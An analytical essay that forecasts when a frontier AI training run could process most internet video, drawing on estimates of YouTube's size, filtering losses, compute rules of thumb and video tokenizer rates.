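# When Training on Most Internet Video Will Fit Within a Frontier AI Compute Budget

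## The question and the quantities it depends on

Pretraining is the first stage in building a large AI model. The model predicts hidden pieces of an enormous amount of raw data, and a training program repeatedly adjusts it to improve its predictions. For the language models behind chatbots, the data is mostly text and the hidden piece is the next fragment of a word. For video, the hidden piece is a later frame or a missing patch of the picture.

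The internet holds trillions of seconds of video, and the largest training runs grow several times larger every year. Eventually one of those runs will have enough computing power to process most of that video. There seems to be no standard published forecast of when this will happen, but researchers have estimated most of the quantities needed to make one.

### How a model learns from video

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a paper about models that predict how their surroundings change, describes video prediction as the most direct version of the general method of withholding part of an experience and having the model fill it in. Researchers set up video prediction in different ways. For *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video* (2026), Hwang, Shen and colleagues took about 7 million YouTube clips, kept one frame for every five seconds, and used an encoder (a network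 that compresses pictures) to turn each frame into a grid of numerical summaries. They then trained an existing language model to read the grids in order and predict each summary from everything before it.

Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, instead cut each clip into small blocks, hid some of them, and trained their model to predict a compressed description of the hidden blocks. They chose not to predict pixels because nobody can predict where every leaf on a tree will be, and training a model to do so would waste effort that could go toward predicting, say, the path of a moving object. Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Language Modeling*, mixed noise into the compressed version of a frame and trained the model to remove it, using the earlier frames as context.

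None of these methods needs labeled video, so almost any footage could be used for training. Labels may not help much anyway. When Hwang and colleagues trained a model to predict captions that a larger model had written for the frames, the results were no better.

Developers want to train on most internet video partly because they want models that can predict how the physical world behaves. Training robots in the real world is slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous, as NVIDIA points out in *Cosmos 3* (2026), and robots can practise more safely in a model that predicts the consequences of their actions. There is some evidence that ordinary video helps. Assran and colleagues pretrained a model on more than a million hours of it. The model then needed less than 62 hours of robot footage to plan pick-and-place movements for robot arms in two labs that had contributed no data. Tong and colleagues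 found that adding plain video to robot-navigation footage improved a model's planning more than adding the same amount of navigation footage did. Developers also want video because text is running short and video is the largest stock of other data.

### Counting the compute

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A training run's compute is the total number of FLOP it uses, while FLOP/s is a speed, the number of FLOP per second. The notation 5e26 means a 5 followed by 26 zeros. A frontier run is one of the largest AI training runs under way at a given date. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model in the database trained with more than 1e26 FLOP.

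A token is the unit that a model takes as input or predicts. A text token is a piece of a word, and a video token is a compressed patch of the picture that sometimes spans several frames. A video tokenizer is the program that turns frames into tokens, and the token rate is the number of tokens it makes from one second of video.

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Many recent models are sparse, meaning they contain many sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. The parameters that a token uses are called active parameters, and they can be a small fraction of the total. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek describes in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion, or about 3%, are active for each token.

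With these terms, the cost of a training run comes down to one rule of thumb:

**training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens**

The 6 comes from counting operations. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token. In the backward pass, the training program works out how to change the model. At every layer it calculates how the error depends on that layer's parameters and on that layer's inputs, the second of which it needs to continue the calculation in the layer before. Each of these two calculations takes another 2 FLOP per parameter per token. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) uses this count. Epoch AI's *Estimation* page applies the same formula to models whose developers do not report their compute, and notes that only the active parameters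 of a sparse model should be counted.

As a small text example, *Mellum2 Technical Report* (Pavlichenko, 2026) describes a model for programmers with 12 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active, pretrained on about 10.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 2.5 billion by 10.6 trillion gives roughly 1.6e23 FLOP. Using all 12 billion parameters would give an estimate almost five times too high.

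The rule leaves out the computation used for attention, which could matter more for video than for text. Nearly all of these models are transformers, which use attention to compare each token with the other tokens in the same sequence. Attention takes more computation per token as the sequence gets longer. According to *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook How To Scale Your Model, attention takes as much computation as everything else combined once the number of tokens in the sequence is eight times the model's width, which is the number of values that represent each token inside the model. For a large model with a width of about 8,000, that happens at around 64,000 tokens.

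At 258 tokens per second, 64,000 tokens is about four minutes of video, so a developer who trained on whole films, each as a single sequence, could need many times the compute the rule predicts. The developer can avoid this by cutting the video into short clips, or by using a design in which most layers attend only over a limited distance, as three of every four do in Mellum 2. The plain rule is probably good enough for a forecast whose other inputs are uncertain by a factor of ten, but it assumes that developers limit the compute used for attention.

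### From seconds of video to a date

The forecast is then a short chain of multiplications:

1. seconds of video × tokens per second = tokens
2. tokens × 6 × active parameters = compute needed
3. compute of a frontier run × fraction of it spent on video = compute available

The crossover date is when the compute available equals the compute needed.

Hwang and colleagues do not report this calculation, but their figures are enough to estimate the training compute of their experiment. Each clip had 16 frames at five-second intervals, so it covered about 80 seconds, and the 7 million clips come to roughly 560 million seconds, or 155,000 hours. The clips became 64.4 billion tokens, or about 115 tokens per second of video. The language model had 1.7 billion parameters, all active. Training it on these tokens takes about 6.6e20 FLOP, excluding the encoder's compute.

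Running exactly the same recipe on 8.8 trillion seconds of video, which is close to the estimates for the whole internet, would take about 1e25 FLOP. That is 2% of the roughly 5e26 FLOP used in a frontier run in mid-2025, so the crossover date would already have passed.

That answer is correct but not very interesting, because a model with 1.7 billion parameters is tiny by current standards and training it on all that video would make little sense. With a higher token rate of 258 and 49 billion active parameters, as in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, training would take 6.7e26 FLOP, slightly more than the whole mid-2025 run. If the developer also follows the compute-optimal rule and enlarges the model in step with the data, compute grows with the square of the number of tokens and the date is much later still. Estimating when the training will fit therefore requires specifying the size of the model.

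### What "affordable" means

"Affordable" could mean that training on most internet video is technically possible, that it fits within the budget of one frontier run, or that it is worth the money.

Epoch AI analyzed whether it is technically possible for training runs to keep growing until 2030. It considered electric power, chip manufacturing, the supply of data, and the unavoidable delays in passing signals through very large models and between chips. It concluded that a run of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade, and that power would most likely be the first limit reached. The hardware for such a run would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and Epoch AI left open whether anyone would pay for it.

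Fitting within a frontier run is a narrower test. The video fits if one of the largest runs under way at a given date, whatever its purpose, uses enough compute to train on it. The budget here is an amount of compute, and spending on that compute keeps rising. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models*, an older analysis, found that the cost of the largest runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016 and projected that it would pass a billion dollars by 2027. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* page, updated in November 2026, puts the growth in training costs at 3.5 times a year.

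It is harder to say whether the video would be worth the money, and the early evidence is mixed. Hwang and colleagues improved their models by training on raw video. Scores rose by an average of 2.9 points across four video benchmarks and 5.1 points across ten image benchmarks, with no loss on text, but those gains appeared within the first 30% of training and then levelled off. Assran and colleagues raised average accuracy by one percentage point when they expanded their collection from 2 million to 22 million videos. Separately, they gained 1.4 points by selecting the more useful scenes from a large YouTube collection instead of training on it unfiltered.

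These models were small, all under 2 billion parameters. A larger one may well learn more from the same footage, and Assran and colleagues saw signs of this. Still, results like these are a reason to doubt that a developer who could train on most internet video would choose to.

The crossover date concerns the second meaning, whether the video fits within one frontier run. Technical possibility is too loose a standard, since a determined buyer could assemble an unusually large run years before everyone else. Whether the training would be worthwhile depends on experiments that nobody has yet published at the relevant scale. One can calculate when the compute would fit, but that date is not a prediction that anyone will do the training.

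### The base case

A calculation needs starting values. The base case uses the following, which are illustrative and will be tested one by one:

- **8.8e12 seconds of video.** This is about 2.4 billion hours, and a little below the round figure of 10 trillion seconds that Epoch AI uses for the whole internet. The million-odd hours in the V-JEPA 2 collection are about 0.04% of it.
- **258 tokens per second.** This is a demanding choice. In its analysis of growth to 2030, Epoch AI considered anything from 2 to 290 text-equivalent tokens per second to be plausible, and took 22 as its central guess.
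- **A frontier run of 5e26 FLOP in mid-2025, growing fourfold a year.** Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* page has a slightly faster fivefold growth for language models since 2020. On the other hand, fourfold growth from this starting point passes 2e29 FLOP in late 2029, so by 2030 the base case is already above the scale that Epoch AI judged feasible.
- **All of the run spent on video.** No developer is likely to do this. It makes the crossover date the earliest one that the other inputs allow.

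Multiplying the first two gives about 2.3e15 (2.3 quadrillion) tokens, more than 200 times as many as Mellum 2 was trained on. The base case leaves model size open because it affects the answer too much to choose one in advance.

Because the compute budget grows fourfold each year, errors in the other inputs have a limited effect on the crossover date. If a developer spends only a quarter of the run's compute on video, the crossover comes one year later. A tenfold error in the number of tokens moves the date by about 20 months for a model of fixed size, and by about 40 months for a model that grows with its data.

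## How much internet video there is and how much could be used

The 8.8 trillion seconds in the base case is an estimate of the video on YouTube alone. There seems to be no count of all the video on the internet, but researchers have estimated YouTube's total several times, always getting between 8 and 9 trillion seconds. The agreement is partly luck, because the latest total is hard to reconcile with the amount of video people now upload.

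### Measuring YouTube by guessing addresses

YouTube seldom publishes its size, but researchers can estimate how many videos it has by testing random video addresses. Each address ends in an 11-character code. The first ten characters can each take 64 values and the last can take 16, so there are 2^64, or about 18.4 quintillion, possible codes. Multiplying that number by the share of random codes that lead to a video gives an estimate of the number of videos.

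McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023) built a random sample this way in *Dialing for Videos*. Almost every guess fails, so they needed shortcuts, such as searching for capital and small letters at the same time. Zuckerman (2023), a member of the team, reports in *How big is YouTube?* that each query tested about 32,000 codes and about one query in 50,000 found a video. Dividing the 18.4 quintillion possible codes by both numbers gives 11.5 billion videos. The team's own estimate at the end of 2023, which used a slightly different method, was 13.3 billion.

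Collecting the first 10,000 videos took months. *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that takes a few hours. YouTube's search engine treats the part of a video's code before a hyphen as a separate word, so searching for a few opening characters finds videos whose codes start with those characters and a hyphen. The method finds only videos whose codes contain a hyphen, but its results were close enough to those from the slower sample that the team now relies on it.

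One good outside check came in April 2025, when YouTube announced that people had uploaded "over 20 billion" videos. Zuckerman and McGrady (2026) report in *The Quotidian Web and the Accidental Archive* that they ran their scripts the next day and got 19.4 billion. Their method counts only public videos, while YouTube's figure may also include private videos, unlisted videos (which people can open only if they have the link), and perhaps deleted ones.

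The method is better at counting videos than at measuring their total length. *One Platform, Four Languages* (McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman, 2025) found that the median English-language video lasted about two minutes, while the mean was more than ten. A small number of very long videos make up much of the total length, so the estimate depends on how many of them happen to be in the sample.

### Twice as many videos, almost no extra hours

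Epoch AI based its round figure of 10 trillion seconds on an earlier estimate by McGrady's team of about 14 billion videos with a mean length of 615 seconds. Zuckerman and McGrady give 15 billion videos with a mean of 558 seconds for mid-2024. The newest figures are from the market research firm Omdia, which counted 29 billion videos with a total running time of 280,000 years on December 30, 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (2026).

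| Estimate | Videos | Mean length | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGrady's team, as cited by Epoch AI | 14 billion | 615 s | 8.6e12 s |
| Zuckerman and McGrady, mid-2024 | 15 billion | 558 s | 8.4e12 s |
| Omdia, December 2025 | 29 billion | 305 s (implied) | 8.8e12 s |

The first two rows are slightly inconsistent, since total running time should not fall by 200 billion seconds when a site gains a billion videos. That suggests sampling error of at least a few percent. The third row is stranger, because the number of videos nearly doubled but the running time barely changed.

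Shorter videos are part of the explanation, but the average length of new videos would have had to fall sharply. Shorts, YouTube's format for brief clips, now make up over 90% of new uploads, according to Omdia figures in Advanced Television's *Research* (2026). Between mid-2024 and the end of 2025, the number of videos rose by 14 billion and their total length by about 0.47 trillion seconds, so the average new video would have lasted 33 seconds. That is short for an average that includes lectures, livestreams and football matches. Among videos uploaded in 2023, McGrady and colleagues found medians of 21 to 39 seconds, depending on the language, but means of 145 to 460 seconds.

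A rough recalculation gives a more plausible total of about 9.8 trillion seconds at the end of 2025. If Shorts in the English sample averaged 30 seconds, the other videos averaged about 14 minutes. If nine in ten new uploads are 20-second Shorts and the rest are 14-minute videos, the mean is about 100 seconds, and 14 billion new uploads add 1.4 trillion seconds.

Omdia's video count is more plausible than its figure for running time. Fourteen billion videos in 18 months is about 25 million a day, and YouTube put its own average at over 20 million a day in early 2025. But almost 10 billion of those videos would have to have been added after the April 2025 check, at nearly 40 million a day. Omdia publicly describes its method only as "an innovative sampling methodology", so it is hard to tell what explains the difference.

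My best reading of these numbers would put the true total about 10% above the base case.

For a model of fixed size, that difference moves the crossover date by only about a month, so the base case keeps 8.8 trillion seconds.

### How fast the stock grows

Omdia's reported running time implies that YouTube grew by about 4% a year between mid-2024 and the end of 2025. The recalculated total of 9.8 trillion seconds implies about 11% a year.

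The language samples give a higher growth rate for 2023. About 26% of the English videos dated from that year, and their mean length was 72% of the overall mean, so they made up about 19% of the total length of English video. Adding that 19% to the earlier 81% is growth of 23%. The same calculation gives 25% for Spanish, 23% for Russian and 60% for Hindi, which expanded quickly after India banned TikTok in 2020. These rates are probably a little high, since people have had less time to delete recent videos.

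A reasonable range for growth in the stock of internet video is therefore 4% to 25% a year, with about 11% most likely. In its high-end case, Epoch AI assumed that the stock would double by 2030, which is about 12% a year from 2024. Even three years of growth at 25% would almost double the stock but delay the crossover by only about six months for a model of fixed size.

### Other platforms and private video

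TikTok is the obvious source to add to YouTube. Steel, Schirmer and colleagues (2025) collected nearly every post from selected periods and estimated that users produced 117 million posts in one day. At about 20 seconds each, that comes to 0.85 trillion seconds a year, or a tenth of YouTube's stock. If there were twice as many posts, a year of TikTok would equal a fifth of that stock. Many of the videos would be duplicates, though, because people post the same clip on several platforms.

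Epoch AI argued that the whole internet probably doesn't hold much more video than YouTube, because YouTube already accounts for 7% of all internet traffic. This is weak evidence, because traffic measures what people watch, and a site could store an enormous amount of video that few people watch. Omdia found that the least-watched 99% of YouTube videos draw only 9% of viewing time.

Private video is even harder to estimate. Phones, security cameras and video calls must produce a great deal of it, but most of it is not on the public internet, and a developer would need the owners' permission to use it. Epoch AI's high-end figure of 40 trillion seconds is a reasonable upper estimate for online video. It is about 4.5 times the base case and would delay the crossover by about 13 months for a model of fixed size.

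### Three shares of the stock

"Most internet video" is too vague to cost, so the calculations use three shares of the base-case stock:

- **1%:** 8.8e10 seconds, or about 24 million hours
- **10%:** 8.8e11 seconds, or about 240 million hours
- **All:** 8.8e12 seconds, or about 2.4 billion hours

"Most" internet video means anything over half of it. If the model's size is fixed, half the stock fits within the compute budget about six months before all of it does, so the date for the full stock is slightly later than the date for most of it.

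Popularity is a poor guide for a developer choosing just 1% of videos to teach a model about the physical world. The most popular 1% draw 91% of viewing time, but Omdia found that music videos take up a third of viewing time, and professional videos tend to have cuts, captions and effects. Zuckerman and McGrady's random samples include family birthdays, religious ceremonies and a homemade advertisement for a used BMW. Hardly anyone watches these videos, but some may show ordinary objects and people behaving normally for minutes at a time.

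Much of the rest is less promising. The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* reports that nearly 30% of the videos checked by hand were about video games. More than half of YouTube videos have shaky camerawork, according to TechSpot's summary of the same line of research.

### What survives filtering

Developers of video models discard most of what they collect. NVIDIA gathered about 20 million hours of video for its first Cosmos models (*Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI*, 2025). It cut the videos wherever the shot changed and threw away pieces shorter than two seconds. It then removed static or jerky footage, the 15% of clips with the worst picture quality, clips with a lot of added text, and unwanted types such as animation and game footage. Removing near-duplicates cut the training data by another 30%. About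 100 million clips remained for pretraining. None was longer than 60 seconds, so they totaled at most 1.7 million hours, or 8% of the original collection.

Other developers report similar losses. *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) reports that NVIDIA kept about 4% of its clips for a later Cosmos model. *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* (2025) describes starting with more than 10 million hours of video and keeping about 800 million segments of 2 to 10 seconds, which total between 0.4 and 2.2 million hours, or at most 22% of the original footage.

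| Dataset | Collected | Kept for pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | Not comparable | Over 1 million hours |
| *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* | 20 million hours | About 100 million clips |
| *HunyuanVideo 1.5 Technical Report* | Over 10 million hours | About 800 million clips |
| *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* | Over 200 million videos | About 200 million clips |
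| *Cosmos 3* | 3 billion videos | 348 million clips |

NVIDIA collected 20 million hours of video for the first Cosmos models, or 0.8% of the base-case stock, so developers have already handled raw collections close to the 1% share. Training sets are much smaller. The HunyuanVideo 1.5 total is at most 0.09% of the stock, and the Cosmos 3 clips would have to average more than 25 seconds to reach 0.1%. Google is not in the table because it has not disclosed a comparable figure.

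If 4% to 22% of all internet video passed similar filters, the 10% share would be a reasonable estimate of how much is worth keeping. The true share could be lower, because NVIDIA chose its raw videos for robotics and driving, and a random YouTube video is probably lower quality. It could also be higher, because these developers wanted models that generate attractive, realistic clips, while a model that only needs to understand video might learn plenty from shaky footage or video game recordings.

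Filtering also does not reduce compute as much as it reduces the data. In its high-end case, Epoch AI assumed that developers would discard 80% of the data and train on the rest ten times. That takes twice as much compute as training once on all the data.

AI-generated video also complicates the count. Omdia lists it among the causes of YouTube's recent growth but gives no share in its public summary. Steel and colleagues found an AI label on only about 0.5% of TikTok posts, but their sample dates from 2024 and uploaders don't always label such videos. A model that trains on generated footage may learn the generator's mistakes about how objects move. If generated clips make up much of the recent growth, the stock of real footage is growing more slowly than the total.

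### Storing and preparing the video

At an assumed 0.2 megabytes per second, a modest-quality stream, the full stock of video takes up about 1.8 exabytes, or 1.8 million terabytes. Storing a single copy on hard drives at an assumed $20 per terabyte would cost about $35 million. Downloading everything in a year would require a steady 450 gigabits per second. Neither the storage cost nor the bandwidth is a serious obstacle for a company that can pay for a frontier training run.

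Processing the video takes more resources. NVIDIA's fastest setup converted 0.37 videos per second to a standard format on one L40S, a chip with built-in video hardware. Better software had made it about 6.5 times faster than the original setup. At that speed, converting all 29 billion YouTube videos would take about 2,500 chip-years if each whole video counts as one, or about 75,000 if each ten-second clip does.

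Captioning also takes a lot of compute. NVIDIA's captioning model described about two clips per second on an H100, a standard AI chip. Captioning the entire stock as ten-second clips would occupy about 14,000 H100s for a year. A training run of 5e26 FLOP, the scale of a frontier run in mid-2025, needs roughly 40,000 H100-years at 40% of the chip's peak speed, so captioning would take about a third as much chip time.

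Developers can avoid most of this compute by applying lightweight filters first and captioning only the video that passes, or by skipping captions, which did not help in Hwang and colleagues' experiment. The compute needed for captioning also stays roughly constant as models grow. In the base case, a frontier run in mid-2028 is 64 times as large as one in mid-2025, and captioning everything would take less than 1% of the 2028 run's compute. *Training Video Foundation Models with NVIDIA NeMo* (2025) describes NVIDIA's ready-made software for splitting, captioning and filtering video.

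### Who can use it

Google owns YouTube and so has far better access to internet video than anyone else. Omdia's analyst Daoud Jackson says that YouTube is the main source of video training data for Gemini, Google's main family of models. Meta and ByteDance also have large video platforms. Other developers have to license video or scrape it (download it automatically, often without the platform's permission). McGrady and colleagues cite a 2024 *New York Times* report that OpenAI had built its speech-recognition program Whisper to process YouTube videos in bulk.

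Scraping has become harder since then. Zheng and colleagues report that YouTube increasingly slows or blocks automated requests, which they attribute partly to companies collecting AI training data. YouTube has also changed how it delivers video, and a widely used download tool has become less reliable. These obstacles interrupt even researchers who want a sample of a few thousand videos. YouTube would surely notice an attempt to copy all 29 billion in a year, which would mean downloading more than 900 every second.

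Copyright could also limit how much video developers can use. In the United States, this depends largely on whether training counts as fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. Epoch AI described this as unresolved in 2024, and the broader question was still open in late 2026. Epoch AI expected copyright to have only a limited effect on the total supply of data, because individual authors would struggle to prove that a developer had used their work and large publishers could sell licenses.

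The same reasoning applies to video, perhaps more strongly. Most uploaders are amateurs with a few dozen viewers. They may have good reason to object, since many never expected strangers to see their videos, but few are likely to sue. The owners of music and professional programs are much more likely to sue, and their work is concentrated among the most-watched videos. A developer worried about lawsuits could leave out the most-watched 1% of videos and still have nearly all the footage.

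## How many tokens a second of video becomes

The token rate is much less certain than the amount of video. A second of video becomes 22 tokens in Epoch AI's central guess, 258 in the base case, and 10,800 if a developer wants a model to reproduce smooth high-definition footage. Most of that spread comes from how much detail the developer wants to keep. Compression also seems to be improving by only about 20% to 25% a year at similar quality.

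### How a video tokenizer works

One second of video at 256×256 pixels and 24 frames per second contains about 4.7 million color values, far too many for a transformer to process one at a time. A tokenizer reduces them to a few hundred or a few thousand tokens in three steps:

1. The developer picks a resolution and a frame rate, and the software shrinks the frames and discards any it doesn't need.
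2. An encoder divides the remaining video into blocks, for example 16 pixels wide, 16 pixels high and 8 frames long, and turns each block into a short list of numbers.
3. For discrete tokens, a quantizer replaces each list with a similar entry from a fixed codebook, so the token is just an entry number. For continuous tokens, the tokenizer keeps the list itself.

*InfoTok* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2025) explains how developers train such a system. A decoder rebuilds the frames from the tokens, and the training program adjusts the encoder and decoder until the rebuilt video is as close as possible to the original. With unlimited tokens, the system could copy every pixel, so the developer limits the number of tokens. Training then favors the information that helps the reconstruction most.

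NVIDIA's discrete Cosmos tokenizer has a codebook of 65,536 entries, so each token carries at most 16 bits. Continuous tokens can carry more. *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used the continuous tokenizer from Wan2.1, an open video generator, to compress computer-generated videos of a Rubik's Cube. Every scored sticker color in 100 test videos was still correct after decoding.

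A model can predict discrete tokens the same way it predicts pieces of words. With continuous tokens, developers usually train the model to remove noise added to them, as Tong and colleagues did. The compute rule is the same for both kinds.

### The token-rate formula

For a tokenizer that uses a fixed grid of blocks, the rate is:

**token rate = (width ÷ spatial factor) × (height ÷ spatial factor) × (frames per second ÷ temporal factor)**

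The spatial factor is the width of a block in pixels, and the temporal factor is its length in frames. With a spatial factor of 16 and a temporal factor of 8:

- 256×256 video at 24 frames per second becomes 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 tokens per second.
- 1280×720 video at 24 frames per second becomes 80 × 45 × 3 = 10,800 tokens per second.

Doubling both the width and the height quadruples the number of tokens per second, and halving the frame rate halves it. The Cosmos tokenizer uses blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and 4 frames, so it produces 6,144 tokens for a second of the smaller video, eight times as many.

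Block sizes can be misleading because some video generators merge neighboring tokens before processing them. Merging each two-by-two square of tokens into one turns 8-pixel blocks into 16-pixel blocks and cuts the number of tokens to a quarter. The compute calculation should count the tokens that the large model processes after any merging.

### The rates that Gemini uses

According to Google, Gemini's standard method takes one frame per second from a video and turns each frame into 258 tokens, or 66 at low resolution. The base case uses the 258-token rate. Google's *Media resolution*, a guide that covers Gemini 3 and Gemini 4, instead lists 280 tokens per frame at high resolution and 70 by default.

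A detailed frame therefore uses about as many tokens as before, but the default is now roughly a quarter of the base-case rate. Google considers 70 tokens a frame sufficient for most video description and action recognition tasks. It recommends 280 only for reading dense text or picking out small details.

Sound adds another 25 tokens per second in the Gemini 3 and 4 figures. The base case excludes sound, which would add about 10% to a rate of 258 tokens per second but more than a third to a rate of 70.

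These rates apply to video that people submit to a finished model. Google could use different rates in pretraining, but these are still a sensible guide because a model is likely to work best on tokens like the ones it trained on. Some recent Gemini models also have a mode that selects the parts of a long video relevant to a user's question, which Google says uses up to 88% fewer tokens. That saving probably doesn't carry over to pretraining, where there is no user question to guide the selection.

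One frame per second is enough to recognize a tennis match but not to follow the ball. Hwang and colleagues sampled only one frame every five seconds, at about 575 tokens per frame, which averages to 115 tokens per second. This gave their model detailed pictures but very little motion, so it would be a poor choice for a developer who wants a model to learn how objects move.

### The 2024 range of 2 to 290

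Epoch AI wanted to add video to an estimate of the world's text data, so it combined several kinds of evidence to estimate how many text tokens would hold as much information as one second of video.

Epoch AI based its lower estimate on speech. People say roughly 2 to 10 words per second, or about 2 to 13 text tokens, and Epoch AI used the bottom of that range. It found a similar minimum for still images in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan et al., 2020). Epoch AI interprets the paper as showing that a 32×32-pixel picture adds about as much information to its caption as two or three more words would.

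For the upper end, Epoch AI used a 2023 tokenizer that turns an image into 256 tokens from a codebook of 2^18 entries. Text tokenizers typically have about 2^16 entries, so an image token can carry up to 18 bits, compared with about 16 for a text token. Multiplying 256 by 18/16 gives the equivalent of about 290 text tokens per image.

Epoch AI's central guess of 22 tokens per second of video comes from TiTok, a 2024 tokenizer that encodes a 256×256 image as 32 tokens. Epoch AI put TiTok's codebook at 2^11 entries, or 11 bits per token, so 32 of its tokens are equivalent to 22 tokens of 16 bits each (32 × 11/16). It then used this figure for a single image as the figure for a second of video.

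Epoch AI called the range an "extremely rough guess". It is based on a mix of evidence, including speech, captions, the output of particular tokenizers and the number of tokens OpenAI charged for an image. Estimating from file sizes gives a different answer. A high-resolution photo takes up about 2 megabytes and a second of compressed video about 0.2, which would make the second of video worth a tenth of a photo. The central guess also treats a second of video as one small still picture, with no motion.

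Another problem with using 22 to estimate compute is that a large model does essentially the same work for each token, regardless of how many bits it carries. Converting to text tokens is reasonable for comparing amounts of information, but a TiTok image passes through the model as 32 tokens, so at one frame per second the compute would be about 45% higher than a rate of 22 implies. Gemini's default of 70 is a little more than twice the corrected figure of 32.

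### Tokenizers from 2020 to 2026

Henighan and colleagues encoded each 64×64 video frame separately as 256 tokens. At 24 frames per second, that would be 6,144 tokens per second for thumbnail-sized video. Later tokenizers use fewer tokens by encoding blocks that span several frames. Many of the newest are adaptive, using more tokens for complicated footage than for simple footage.

Ye and colleagues show why this helps with an example. Suppose that only four videos exist, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and that each token has two possible values. A fixed-length tokenizer needs two tokens for every video. An adaptive one can use one token for the most common video, two for the next and three for each of the other two, for an average of 1.75. By information theory, no tokenizer that reproduces the videos exactly can have a lower average.

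Real tokenizers adapt the number of tokens to the clip in different ways. *EVATok* (Xiong, Liew and colleagues, 2026) divides a 16-frame clip into four periods and allows each period 32, 64, 128, 256 or 512 tokens. A small network picks one of the 625 possible combinations for each clip. *Keep-or-Drop?* (Lee, Go and colleagues, 2026) presents KATok, which scores every token and drops the uninformative ones. KATok needs only 28 tokens for a solid white clip.

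*DeltaRAE* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies an idea from ordinary video compression to a tokenizer for long videos. The tokenizer processes frames in groups of four. Every tenth group gets a full set of 256 tokens, and the nine groups after it get 32 tokens each, mostly to record changes. A one-minute video has 36 of these ten-group cycles, so it becomes 36 × (256 + 9 × 32) = 19,584 tokens, or about 326 per second.

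Researchers usually measure reconstruction quality with Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) or peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). FVD compares the overall statistics of real and reconstructed videos, and lower is better. PSNR measures the error in individual pixels, and higher is better. An increase of 10 decibels (dB) means the squared error is a tenth as large. Scores from different test sets are not comparable.

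| Year | Tokenizer | Input | Tokens | Reconstruction quality | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Frame-by-frame | 16 frames, 64×64 | 4,096 | No comparable score | Henighan and colleagues |
| 2022 | TATS | 16 frames, 128×128 | 1,024 | FVD 162 (UCF-101) | Xiong and colleagues |
| 2023 | MAGVIT-v2 | 16 frames, 128×128 | 1,280 | FVD 8.6 (UCF-101) | Xiong and colleagues |
| 2024 | OmniTokenizer | 16 frames, 128×128 | 1,280 | FVD 42 (UCF-101) | Xiong and colleagues |
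| 2024 | TiTok | One image, 256×256 | 32 | No comparable score | Epoch AI |
| 2025 | Cosmos, discrete | 16 frames, 256×256 | 4,096 | FVD 49, PSNR 30.0 dB (TokenBench) | Ye and colleagues |
| 2025 | InfoTok | 16 frames, 256×256 | About 3,300 on average | FVD 49, PSNR 30.1 dB (TokenBench) | Ye and colleagues |
| 2026 | EVATok | 16 frames, 128×128 | 774 on average | FVD 9.7 (UCF-101) | Xiong and colleagues |
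| 2026 | KATok | 16 frames, 256×256 | 366 on average | FVD 5.1, PSNR 31.2 dB (Panda-70M) | Lee and colleagues |
| 2026 | DeltaRAE, short clips | 16 frames, 224×224 | 736 | FVD 8.1 (UCF-101, scored at 128×128) | Yu and colleagues |

### How fast compression improves

The best baseline for measuring progress is MAGVIT-v2, from late 2023, because two newer tokenizers have similar scores on the same test. EVATok uses 40% fewer tokens than MAGVIT-v2 with slightly worse FVD, and DeltaRAE uses 43% fewer with slightly better FVD. These comparisons imply that the same number of tokens covers about 22% and 20% more video each year, respectively. The first and last rows of the table can't be meaningfully compared, because their frame sizes and quality are so different.

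A third pair of tokenizers gives a similar result. InfoTok, which appeared 11 months after the Cosmos tokenizer, matches its FVD with about 20% fewer tokens, a gain of roughly 26% a year.

This may not continue, because much of the measured progress may come from an improvement that developers can make only once. The adaptive version of Xiong and colleagues' tokenizer used 24% fewer tokens than the fixed-length version on one dataset and 30% fewer on another. InfoTok's saving comes from the same basic idea.

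FVD also misses some losses of detail, so two tokenizers with the same FVD may preserve different amounts of it. When Xiong and colleagues added a video-recognition network to the training of a tokenizer with a fixed budget of 1,024 tokens, its FVD improved from 63 to 13, but its PSNR worsened from 27.8 to 26.7 dB.

Some comparisons suggest much faster progress, partly because they use a weak baseline. Lee and colleagues report that KATok reconstructs video better with 366 tokens than a 2024 version of OmniTokenizer does with 5,120. Merging squares of four tokens reduces the 5,120 to 1,280, so the large model processes about 3.5 times fewer tokens with KATok. That is still progress of almost 80% a year, but OmniTokenizer's FVD on UCF-101 (lower is better) was nearly five times that of the older MAGVIT-v2.

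A gain of 20% to 25% a year is a reasonable working estimate. At 22%, the base-case rate of 258 tokens a second would fall to about 95 after five years, and the crossover for a model of fixed size would come less than a year sooner. The base case holds the rate constant, which is a little pessimistic, though Google's rates for a detailed frame show no decline.

### What limits the gain

Using fewer tokens eventually means losing detail. Ye and colleagues tested one version of InfoTok at three sizes. InfoTok's FVD was 54 at 81% of the Cosmos tokenizer's data and 71 at 56%, which is not much worse. At 31% it rose to 155, and the reconstructions kept a scene's overall structure but lost its fine details. *Soft Tail-dropping for Adaptive Visual Tokenization* (2026) similarly reports that another adaptive tokenizer improved on every quality measure when it used more tokens.

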